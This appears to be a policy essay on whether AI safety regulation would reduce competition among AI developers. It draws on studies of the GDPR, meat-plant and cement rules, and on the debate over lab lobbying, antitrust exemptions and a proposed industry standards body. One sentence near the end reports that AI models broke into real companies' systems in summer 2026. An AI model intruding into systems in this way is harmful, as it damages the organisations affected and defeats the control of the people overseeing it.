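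Hardly any suppliers left the market. The largest one to disappear from websites with mainly European visitors had served only 101 of those sites. Instead, customers moved to the largest suppliers, perhaps because these had better products or seemed less likely to cause legal trouble. The free-entry model doesn't account for this shift, because in that model a rule concentrates a market only by removing firms. A hospital worried about its own liability might likewise choose a leading company's AI model over a newcomer's, even if both had passed the same tests.

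The effect had faded by the end of the year, except in advertising, but the fading is hard to interpret. Websites had added about 6 percent more suppliers in the year before the law, so a return to the old level may still mean a small lasting loss compared with that trend. Because the law affected websites around the world, Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. Websites may also have become less careful because regulators fined none of them over these practices until December 2020. Websites dropped suppliers again, and concentration rose again, when the industry revised its consent system in 2020 and when a French enforcement deadline arrived in 2021. The study had no data on prices, so it can't show whether Google gained any power to charge more.

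Websites with only a few European visitors dropped about twice as many suppliers as those with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect the fines explain this, since a website with little to gain from Europe still risked a fine of 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. Anthropic's proposed penalties, which also rise with global revenue, could give a foreign AI developer a similar reason to stay out of a small market.

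### Did the GDPR remove a third of all apps?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger effect on apps. The study tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 did when GDPR enforcement began. The number of available apps fell by about a third, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 percent.

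Researchers at the University of Oxford replied in 2022 that Google itself had probably removed many of the missing apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, then carried out its first large purge of outdated ones. On one day in March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect, Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number in its store stayed level in the quarter when the GDPR took effect.

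Janßen and colleagues found that apps requesting sensitive data were more likely to disappear, as one would expect if the GDPR were responsible. But Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy. Apps from developers in countries such as Japan and India disappeared about as often as European ones, which could be because the GDPR also affected developers outside Europe or because Google was removing apps worldwide. So the study can't establish how many apps disappeared because of the GDPR.

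The evidence on new apps is stronger. By late 2018, Apple's store was also receiving about half as many new apps as before, which Google's purge can't explain. The decline on both platforms began before enforcement, perhaps because developers were preparing for the law, but it could also have another cause. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey covered only developers still in business, so it may understate the effect.

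Besides imposing compliance costs, the GDPR made it harder to earn money from targeted advertising, and 38 percent of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. An AI safety rule would raise a developer's costs but usually wouldn't change how it earns money.

### What the missing apps were worth

The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3 percent of use, so few people would have missed them. The apps that developers never launched may have mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as the total number of new apps. This suggests that developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, because otherwise the law would have deterred mainly the failures.

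This qualifies the earlier conclusion that losing a distant follower does little to slow the leading AI developers. That may be true at first, but if nobody can predict which laboratories will succeed, a rule that deters new ones will also prevent some future rivals, perhaps including one like DeepSeek.

Nobody has directly measured the value of the lost apps or of the added privacy. Using a model of how people choose apps, Janßen and colleagues estimated that users would lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps once the smaller generations of new apps had replaced all the older ones, or 17.5 percent if developers can partly predict an app's success. The larger loss is worth about $29 per user per year. They valued the privacy gain at $1 to $11, based on other researchers' estimates of what people would pay to avoid intrusive apps. Both figures are rough because the researchers had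 no reliable way to tell how users respond to prices, and the privacy figure counts only the permissions apps request, such as access to a phone's location or contacts.

### Did privacy improve because apps changed or because they left?

The app data also make it possible to roughly separate the conduct effect from the entry effect. Over the whole study, 52 percent of apps asked for at least one sensitive permission. Of these, 30 percent disappeared within a quarter of the law taking effect, compared with 16 percent of the others. Even if no surviving app had changed, these departures alone would have lowered the share of apps asking for sensitive permissions from 52 to about 47 percent.

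Weighting apps by use gives a different result. The share of intrusive apps fell from 75 to 71 percent, but the apps that left accounted for only about 3 percent of use. Even if all of them were intrusive, their departure would explain less than one point of that four-point drop. The rest came from changes in the remaining apps, less intrusive new apps or users switching apps, and part of it continued an older trend.

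A count of AI developers could mislead in the same way. If the danger a developer poses depends on how many people use its models, safety would improve little if many small developers left. It would improve more if a rarely used model could do as much harm as a popular one, as it might by helping someone make a biological weapon. An app that collects phone numbers, by contrast, does less harm when fewer people use it.

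### A safety plan for every meat plant

In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required every meat and poultry plant to identify where contamination could occur and write a plan to control it. Plants also had to test for bacteria. The largest had to have their plans in place by January 1998, those with 10 to 500 employees a year later, and the smallest by January 2000.

In *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations*, Muth, Karns and colleagues (2002) compared the numbers of plants that closed and opened before and during this period. They used government records of every federally inspected plant that slaughtered at least one animal a week.

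| Size of plant | Closed, 1993–96 | Closed, 1996–2000 | Opened, 1993–96 | Opened, 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small (under 10 employees or $2.5 million in sales) | 12.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| Small (10 to 500 employees) | 16.4% | 17.0% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| Large (over 500 employees) | 3.4% | 1.6% | 11.9% | 0% |

The closure rate among very small plants rose by more than half, partly because the second period was longer. More very small plants also opened, probably because the economy was strong. Their total number fell by 7 percent, compared with 5 percent in the earlier, shorter period, so the yearly decline hardly changed. Looking only at closures would greatly overstate how much the rule reduced the number of firms.

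The smallest plants did not clearly face higher costs per pound of meat. Muth and colleagues learned in interviews that large plants had bought equipment such as steam pasteurisers and hired as many as 20 quality-control workers. The smallest typically gave someone already working there, often the owner, about an hour of extra work a day. Some may have closed because nobody there knew how to write a plan. Many stopped making seasonal or ethnic products because each type of product needed its own plan. A small AI developer that had to write a risk report for each model might similarly release fewer models.

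A follow-up study by Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007), *Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation*, found that small meat plants were more likely to close while the rule was coming into force than before it, but less likely afterwards. The rule may have hastened the closure of weak plants that would soon have failed anyway. For small poultry plants, the likelihood of closure changed little at first, with possibly some effect later. These studies did not examine whether meat became safer.

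### Who paid for cleaner cement?

Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, argued that environmental rules affect entry, investment and market power, and that the usual cost estimates miss these effects because they rely on asking engineers what firms will have to buy. Ryan studied the American cement industry, where plants are expensive and a few firms dominate each region, before and after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990.

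Ryan first estimated how firms behaved in different market conditions, including when they built, expanded or closed plants, and then worked out what costs would make that behaviour profitable. If firms stop entering markets that would once have attracted them, the estimated cost of entry rises.

Ryan concluded that the 1990 law had significantly raised the sunk cost of entering the industry. The resulting loss to buyers and producers together was between $810 million and $3.2 billion. Established firms gained because fewer newcomers competed with them, although an engineering estimate would have shown them losing money. The main weakness is that Ryan inferred the cost of entry from firms' behaviour. If firms avoided building plants after 1990 for a reason the model left out, his estimate of the increase in that cost would be too high.

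The earlier cost sheet for AI developers is an engineering estimate. It includes what the leading company would pay, but not what it might gain if new companies stayed out of the market.

### Why studies of the whole economy disagree

Researchers had reason to expect an effect in data protection, meat and cement. Studies that cover many industries at once are less likely to select the worst examples, and their results are more mixed.

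Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, used a database that measures, from the text of federal rules, how much regulation applies to each industry. They compared this with how often new businesses opened and how many jobs firms created or cut. More regulated industries did not show a larger decline, so they concluded that federal rules could not explain the long fall in American start-ups.

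Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), in *The Failure of Free Entry*, examined whether new firms still entered the industries with the highest expected profits. They measured expected profits by Tobin's Q, the market value of an industry's firms divided by the book value of their assets. Until the late 1990s, more new firms entered industries with a higher Q, but this link then disappeared. They attributed the change to lobbying and regulation, which held back small firms more than large ones, especially in industries that lobbied heavily.

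Gutiérrez and Philippon's argument depends partly on ruling out another explanation, that entry weakened because large firms had become more efficient than small ones. They found no sign of this, but some of their tests had limited power to detect it, according to a research brief on their work from the Cato Institute, a think tank.

The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose 100 firms a year enter an industry, and ten of them could seriously challenge the leaders. If a rule stops five of those ten, the leaders face half as many serious challengers, but the number of new firms falls by only 5 percent, which a study of the whole economy could easily miss. A text-based measure of regulation also doesn't capture how much each rule matters. A short rule that bans a product may deter more firms than a hundred pages on how to fill in a form, and a long rule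 may consist mostly of exemptions.

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) measured costs more directly, using detailed records of the jobs in each workplace to estimate the share of a firm's wages that paid for compliance work. The average share was between 1.3 and 3.3 percent from 2002 to 2014. The published version found that firms with about 500 employees spent a 47 percent larger share than the smallest firms, and that the largest firms also spent a smaller share than those in the middle. A likely reason is that many rules exempt small firms, while very large firms can spread fixed costs over more business.

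This doesn't show that regulation places a light burden on new firms, because the records omit any small firm that a rule stopped from opening. The measure also omits most of what firms pay outside lawyers and consultants, although surveys cited in the Cato Institute's summary of the study suggest that these fees are under a tenth of compliance costs in finance and manufacturing. The pattern did not hold for banks, where the smallest carried the heaviest burden, perhaps because banking law gives small firms fewer exemptions than other laws do.

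For AI developers, the result suggests that exempting small companies moves the heaviest burden to those just above the threshold. The cost sheet suggested the same for the smallest developer that counts as "large" under the FRONTIER Act.

### Which features of a rule go with exit?

**One-off costs** have the clearest link to the number of firms, but their effect depends on who must pay. Existing meat plants had to write safety plans to stay open, and the weakest closed around the deadline. In the cement industry, the added cost fell mainly on new entrants, so established firms stayed and gained. An AI rule that required every developer to build a testing team by a certain date would resemble the meat rule, while one that exempted existing models would be closer to the cement case.

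Applying the same rules to every firm probably does the most harm to those that earn very little. The GDPR applied to apps with hardly any users, whose developers had little reason to pay for legal advice. The meat rule gave the smallest plants two extra years to comply but imposed the same basic duties, and their closure rate still rose. Extra time helps only firms that will eventually earn enough to cover the cost.

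**Delay** played little part in these cases, since neither the GDPR nor the meat rule made firms wait for a regulator to approve each product. The evidence that waiting harms small firms comes mainly from the drug and medical device industries.

**Legal uncertainty** seems to have mattered under the GDPR. More than a third of the surveyed app developers said they did not understand its details, and one had removed several small apps because the law was unclear. Websites moved towards the biggest suppliers in the first week, before regulators had fined anyone, and the shift faded as the industry settled on its own view of what the law required. Weak enforcement may also have caused the shift to fade, and the two causes are hard to separate. An AI law with vague standards could push customers towards the leading developers in the same way, and a start-up with a year's funding might run out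 of money before the standards became clear.

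## Are leading AI companies asking for rules in order to keep rivals out?

Established cement companies gained from the 1990 clean-air law whether or not they had wanted it. The leading AI companies have openly asked for regulation, and critics accuse them of wanting a *regulatory moat*, which is the protection from competitors that a firm gains when a rule is costly for others to meet. These critics are claiming both that the companies intend to keep rivals out and that their proposals would do so, and evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for the other.

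### The argument for a moat

The strongest version of the argument can be true even if no one is lying. A leading developer may sincerely fear what its models could do. It hires specialists, pays outside evaluators and then asks the government to require the same of everyone. Officials know less about the technology than the company does, so they base the rule on the company's existing methods. The company's costs hardly change, but a newcomer has to pay for all of these measures. If that expense deters future rivals, the company benefits without having planned it.

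Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators the same kind of access to Anthropic that its employees have, and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same.

Salop and Scheffman would expect a dominant firm that wanted to raise its rivals' costs to adopt a costly practice and then ask for a law imposing it on everyone. But a company that adopted the practice for the sake of safety would ask for the same law, because it would otherwise be at a disadvantage to rivals that hadn't. So the request alone doesn't show which motive a company has.

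### How the dispute developed

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. He also asked Congress to spare small companies and open-source projects. Three weeks later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, which applied Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. In Andreessen's account, the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if the government protected a cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source competitors.

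In October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about being afraid of AI, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the rush of state laws. Clark told Bloomberg that the attack was perplexing, since Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. Amodei added a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. That is a good answer for start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models, but those that train their own models are competitors, and Anthropic would lose little if they closed.

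By August 2026 Amodei had called for compulsory testing modelled on aviation, and Sacks, who had left the government, repeated the accusation. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that another investor criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Amodei responded on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, mostly by exempting companies with little revenue or less capable models. Sacks then compared an AI regulator to the state offices that issue American driving licences. He predicted that developers would face long queues for approval, which China would not impose on its own developers.

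Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison is weak because a restaurant is cheap to open, and diners would still have plenty of choice if the rules forced a few hundred to close. The market for frontier AI has room for only a few developers, even without regulation.

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, extended the charge to the other large American laboratories. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (2026), Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but calls these companies "a cartel by any other name". Gomez says they want competition law relaxed while they write the safety standards and decide how fast the technology advances.

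A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to raise prices or limit what they sell. The word fits a coordinated slowdown much better than Amodei's testing proposal, because competitors in a slowdown would be agreeing to hold back their products. The testing proposal isn't a cartel, since it would let a government block Anthropic's own models.

### What each side stands to gain

The critics have commercial interests too.

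| | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Compulsory testing and a coordinated slowdown | Leads the market and already does much of what the rules would require |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Compulsory federal rules and international standards | As for Anthropic |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A standards body that the industry pays for | As for Anthropic, with a very rich parent company |
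| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against a new federal body | Would face standards that three rivals had helped to write |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Rejects the warnings of catastrophe | Sells chips, and a slowdown could reduce demand for them |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | Against licensing | Funds AI start-ups, and sat on Meta's board when he made the charge |
| David Sacks, investor | Against any AI regulator | Has invested in many technology companies |
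| Aidan Gomez, Cohere | For rules, if the leaders don't write them | Sells AI to customers that want to depend less on the leaders |

The *New York Times* counted at least 449 companies with ties to AI among Sacks's investments in late 2025. Sacks denied having a conflict of interest. Cohere benefits directly from distrust of the American laboratories. Fortune (2026) reported that it has agreed to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha to build a transatlantic AI company that would be worth about $20 billion. But Gomez's support for some regulation is not new. He told Axios (2023) that he welcomed governments' early interest in regulation.

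Almost everyone in the table holds the view that would benefit their company, so their views are weak evidence of sincerity. Better evidence comes from people who lose something by holding their opinion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote that AI could kill everyone. These warnings make it unlikely that the laboratories invented the danger for their lobbyists, but they don't show what the executives believe or that their proposals would reduce the danger.

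### Were the credit-rating agencies a government-made cartel?

Gomez's main historical example is the American market for credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Gomez writes that in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved three agencies' ratings for use in its capital rules and never published criteria for approving other agencies. Twenty-five years later, there were still only three approved agencies. They then gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, with disastrous results in the financial crisis.

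This account is mostly accurate, but it leaves out that the SEC admitted newcomers. The economist Lawrence White's 2010 history, *The Credit Rating Agencies*, counts four between 1975 and 2000. All four disappeared through mergers, which brought the number back to three: Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. The SEC approved two more before the crisis, in 2003 and 2005.

New agencies still faced a real barrier, because the SEC's staff looked mainly for agencies that the market already recognised nationally, and a new agency could hardly gain recognition while regulators ignored its ratings. Congress required a clearer procedure in 2006, and the number of approved agencies soon rose to ten. Yet the original three still accounted for more than 90 percent of outstanding ratings in the early 2020s, perhaps because investors had already become used to them by the time of the reform.

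Gomez's account is weakest on why the ratings failed. Before the SEC's decision in 1975, the agencies had already begun charging the borrowers they rated, which gave them a reason to be generous. More competition could make that problem worse, since a borrower can take its business to whichever agency promises the best rating. In a 2011 study, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch won customers from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, those two agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default.

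The example also concerns the companies that do the rating, not the companies they rate, so it is a useful warning about AI auditors but doesn't show that testing rules would keep out AI developers. If the law recognised only a few auditors and let developers choose and pay them, audits could be both expensive and lenient. Approving more auditors would lower prices but might make audits even more lenient, unless someone other than the developer chose the auditor.

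### The antitrust exemption

Competition law is an obstacle to a voluntary slowdown. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes real concern inside the laboratories that working together on safety could attract antitrust investigations. Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier includes common limits on how fast companies in democratic countries advance, and he acknowledges that some of this coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

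Earlier in the year senators tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. In July Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would exempt two activities:

- sharing information or help in good faith to deal with a listed security risk, such as the theft of a model or its use to build weapons
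- agreeing to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI, for the exclusive purpose of reducing such a risk

The bill has safeguards. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they began a joint delay. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove this or the agreement was likely to increase overall risk.

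But the companies would only have to give notice, not wait for approval, and the notice would stay secret, so a rival that lost business because of an agreement might never learn its terms. The text explicitly excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts from the exemption for sharing information, but not from the exemption for agreements to delay or limit AI. It also doesn't confine those agreements to the companies' own models. If several laboratories and a cloud provider agreed to deny computing power to a developer they considered dangerous, they could argue that the exemption covered them. They would still have to prove their purpose, and a court might well reject the argument, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the ban on boycotts to agreements to delay or limit AI.

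The sponsors present the bill mainly as a defence against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Senator Adam Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), describes foreign laboratories that copy American models at a fraction of the cost. Preventing this would protect the leaders' market position far more directly than a testing rule, because copying is one of the cheapest ways to catch up. It could also improve security if the copies lacked the original's safeguards. Google is the only frontier developer among the endorsers, which also include several AI safety groups that don't sell models.

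Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed giving companies an antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance from the competition agencies. One warned of a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court rejected this defence.

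Under existing law, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department before acting, and the department replies with a public letter stating whether it intends to object. This takes longer than giving notice, but it lets competitors see the plan. Some lawyers want more certainty. One proposal in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, would have Congress protect safety cooperation as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. A later Lawfare article argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and also the most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

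### Why a slowdown could pay

A coordinated slowdown can raise developers' profits even if it keeps no rivals out. In the earlier frontier example, five developers each spent $10 billion on a generation of models and made a profit of $1.1 billion. Suppose each generation lasts a year, and the five agree to extend it to 18 months. If customers keep paying the same amount per year, each developer still earns $11.1 billion a year before its fixed cost. But the $10 billion fixed cost is now spread over 18 months, or about $6.7 billion a year, so yearly profit rises to $4.4 billion.

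Those profits would attract competitors. A sixth developer that previously could not cover its costs could now enter and earn about $1.5 billion a year if it kept to the same schedule. It might earn more by ignoring the schedule and selling a newer model. The five could keep their extra profit only if something else, such as high compliance costs, kept the sixth out. A slowdown that applied only to the leaders would weaken their protection from competition by giving smaller developers time to catch up. Critics have more reason to worry about a slowdown combined with costly entry rules than about either alone.

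Companies have misused technical cooperation before. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had used technical meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Unlike that agreement, which made the companies' cars worse for public health, an honest AI slowdown would make products safer. But an outsider would find it hard to tell an honest slowdown from one meant to raise profits without seeing what the companies did with the time. Embedded evaluators could help if they reported to someone besides the companies.

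### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis proposed the standards body in an essay published in July 2026. It would resemble FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that labs would at first submit models for review voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The reviews could later become a condition for selling a model, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

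OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set AI safety standards, the Straits Times reported. The details come from unnamed people who spoke to the news site The Information. Its article *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by early 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but nobody has announced what enforcement powers it would have (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

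The three companies had originally wanted federal oversight. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, report that in July the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push to Set Up an AI Safety Organisation* (Li, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, attributes the plan's collapse to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Companies that opposed regulation are therefore partly responsible for the lack of oversight, and it is not good evidence that the three wanted to escape supervision.

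Without oversight, the AI body would differ from FINRA in two important ways. American law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join FINRA, but the AI body could not force anyone to join, so it would be a weaker barrier to entry than FINRA could be. The SEC must also approve most of FINRA's rules, whereas no public agency would check whether the AI body's standards favoured its founders.

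A voluntary standard can still keep companies out if important customers insist on it. If hospitals, insurers and government departments bought only certified models, a developer without a certificate would lose much of its market. Li reports that Meta and many open-weight developers would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, and that some people in the industry fear they would have little part in writing standards that might later apply to them. These developers would avoid the expense of the first round, but the founders would have settled the methods by the time the others had to comply. An open-weight developer could not pass a test that depended on controlling access to the model, for example, however safe its model was.

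Most of the alternatives keep some role for industry. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, argues from financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can fill a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' offer to set standards if governments and civil society also take part and the standards are enforceable. Either approach would make it harder for the founders to write standards that suit only themselves.

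### Who lobbied for and against the rules?

If safety rules reliably protected the leaders, the leaders should have supported them. Their record is mixed.

| Proposal | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Anthropic, cautiously and after amendments; Elon Musk, who owned xAI | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | Technology trade groups |
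| Standards body with federal backing (2026) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | Meta, Nvidia |
| Antitrust exemption (2026) | Google | Cohere |

SB 1047 is the most informative case because it would have been a binding safety law. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe and allowed the state to sue those developers. Most of the leading companies opposed it, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. They would have had a reason to support it if they had expected to gain more from reduced competition than they would spend on compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest models and might miss smaller dangerous ones.

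Many start-up founders opposed SB 1047 too, although it would not have covered them. Some feared that large companies would stop releasing the open-weight models that start-ups built their products on, because the original developer might be liable for what others did with a model. Exempting small companies doesn't prevent this kind of harm.

OpenAI's position has changed repeatedly. When Altman was asking for licences in 2023, the company had already lobbied the European Union to keep its general-purpose models out of the strictest category of the AI Act, *Time* reported. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. That year OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules. By September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress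 for mandatory rules. If OpenAI had consistently wanted regulation to keep rivals out, it probably wouldn't have spent two years fighting strict laws. Its record suggests instead that it prefers rules it can influence, which is a separate problem because such rules don't necessarily keep anyone out.

Anthropic has been more consistent, and its history is harder to reconcile with the charge. It backed safety rules when it was much smaller than Google, so a fixed compliance cost would have been a heavier burden on Anthropic than on Google. By August 2026, according to Bloomberg figures that Kahn cites, its revenue was running at more than seven times the rate of late 2025, so it stands to gain more from a barrier to entry now than when it first took its position. But Anthropic asked California to weaken SB 1047 before giving the bill its cautious support. It wanted the state to have less power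 to act before harm occurred, and it opposed creating a new agency to supervise developers. In 2026 it asked for the government to have the power to block models in advance. Amodei says the dangers were still too uncertain in 2024 for detailed rules, though a critic could reply that Anthropic accepted strict rules only once it could afford them.

The timing also doesn't show whether the leading companies want rules in order to keep rivals out. A July newsletter from Fortune (2026) reported both the growing support for Hassabis's plan and the surprise success of Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot. That success gave the leaders a new competitive reason to want rules, but they also had a new safety reason, because models had broken into the systems of real companies that summer.

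### What research on capture has found

Regulatory capture can produce weak rules as well as strict ones. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how capture might happen in the United States. The experts worried mainly that companies would obtain no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others, which is almost the opposite of Sacks's complaint.

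Fifteen of the 17 experts interviewed mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems the government considers. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. A company could use any of these to protect itself from competitors, and agenda-setting fits the claim that laboratories draw attention to catastrophes because they have already prepared for them. But the study recorded experts' opinions and did not measure whether the companies' efforts had changed any law. The interviews also took place before the leading companies began asking for binding federal rules in 2026.

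The philosopher Thomas Metcalf, in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), treats capture as a serious risk for safety regulation in particular. The warning is reasonable, since the regulator would need expertise that few people outside the companies have. But the argument is theoretical, and it doesn't establish how often companies will capture AI rules or whether newcomers would suffer.

### Can anyone tell a moat from a safety measure?

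Companies' motives are a poor guide to the effects of rules. The American drug industry fought much of the bill that became the 1962 amendments, yet Thomas found that the largest companies ended up gaining from weaker competition. So SB 1047 could have protected Google and Meta even though they opposed it. A rule can also work when a company that supports it stands to profit. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, supported international limits on them. It was well placed to sell the substitutes, but the limits that followed still helped the ozone layer recover.

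Some of the companies' future choices would be better evidence of their motives than their speeches are, because a company that wants safety should choose differently from one that wants to keep rivals out.

| If a government proposed... | A company seeking a moat would... | A company seeking safety would... |
|---|---|---|
| Free public testing for small developers | Oppose it | Support it |
| A useful test that the leaders don't yet perform | Oppose it | Support it |
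| Different ways to prove that a model is safe | Insist on its own method | Accept any reliable method |
| A slowdown that bound only the leaders | Oppose it | Accept it, unless smaller developers were also dangerous |
| Seats for open-weight developers on the standards body | Resist | Agree |

A company's position on free testing is probably the clearest of these tests of its motives. Free testing would keep the safety requirement and remove much of the disadvantage to newcomers, so a company that opposed it would need to give another reason, such as doubts about the quality of a public laboratory. Hassabis's proposal is a partial version because industry would pay most of the cost of large-scale testing. The leaders would subsidise their smaller competitors if each member paid in proportion to its revenue, but a flat fee would favour the leaders.

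Share prices could help show whether a rule would benefit the leading AI companies, whatever their motive for supporting it. If their shares rose when a strict testing bill came closer to passing, that would suggest investors expected the protection from rivals to be worth more than the cost of compliance. A fall would suggest the opposite. The test would work best for a company that earns most of its money from AI, on a day with little other news about the industry.

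## Does a smaller field defeat the aim of spreading control over AI?

*Deconcentration* is policy that aims to spread control of an industry among more independent firms, for example by breaking up integrated companies. Many people who want this for AI also want safety rules. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes that Congress create one agency to enforce safety testing and encourage competition. If testing drove developers out of the market, the agency's safety work would undo some of its work on competition.

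### Why some people want more developers

Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, cites the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, who argue that market power in AI both lowers the wages of displaced workers and raises the price of AI. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models while also selling applications that compete with their customers' products. With only three such suppliers, a start-up that gets slow service or a high price has few alternatives.

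The political worry is what a few companies could do with so much influence. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, fears that one or a few companies will control the AI agents that book restaurants and choose health insurance for people.

Independent developers can also check each other. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that researchers without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge a claim about a frontier model. A regulator that doubts such a claim may then need to ask a rival developer. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, adds that competitors have a reason to examine each other's systems, and to publish safety research because it makes them look responsible. If developers use different training methods, a hidden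 flaw in one method will also not affect every model.

Some legal scholars reject this case for intervention. Barnett (2026) calls it "precrime antitrust", a reference to punishing people for crimes they have not yet committed.

### What would a break-up do to compliance costs?

Proposals differ in which businesses they would separate. Axios (2025) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to break up OpenAI. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several options, such as keeping cloud companies out of model development or barring chip designers from investing in AI developers.

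Suppose an integrated company has $50 billion in yearly revenue and spends $100 million a year, or 0.2 percent, on compliance. The government splits it into five companies with $10 billion in revenue each. If all five train their own models and must each repeat the compliance work, each spends $100 million, or 1 percent of its revenue, and the total rises to $500 million. The $100 million figure is realistic for work that doesn't shrink with the company, since the leader in the earlier cost sheet spent $125 million on tests, audits and reporting.

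A company with $10 billion in revenue would be very unlikely to close over a cost equal to 1 percent of its revenue, but the same cost would take 10 percent of the revenue of a successor with only $1 billion.

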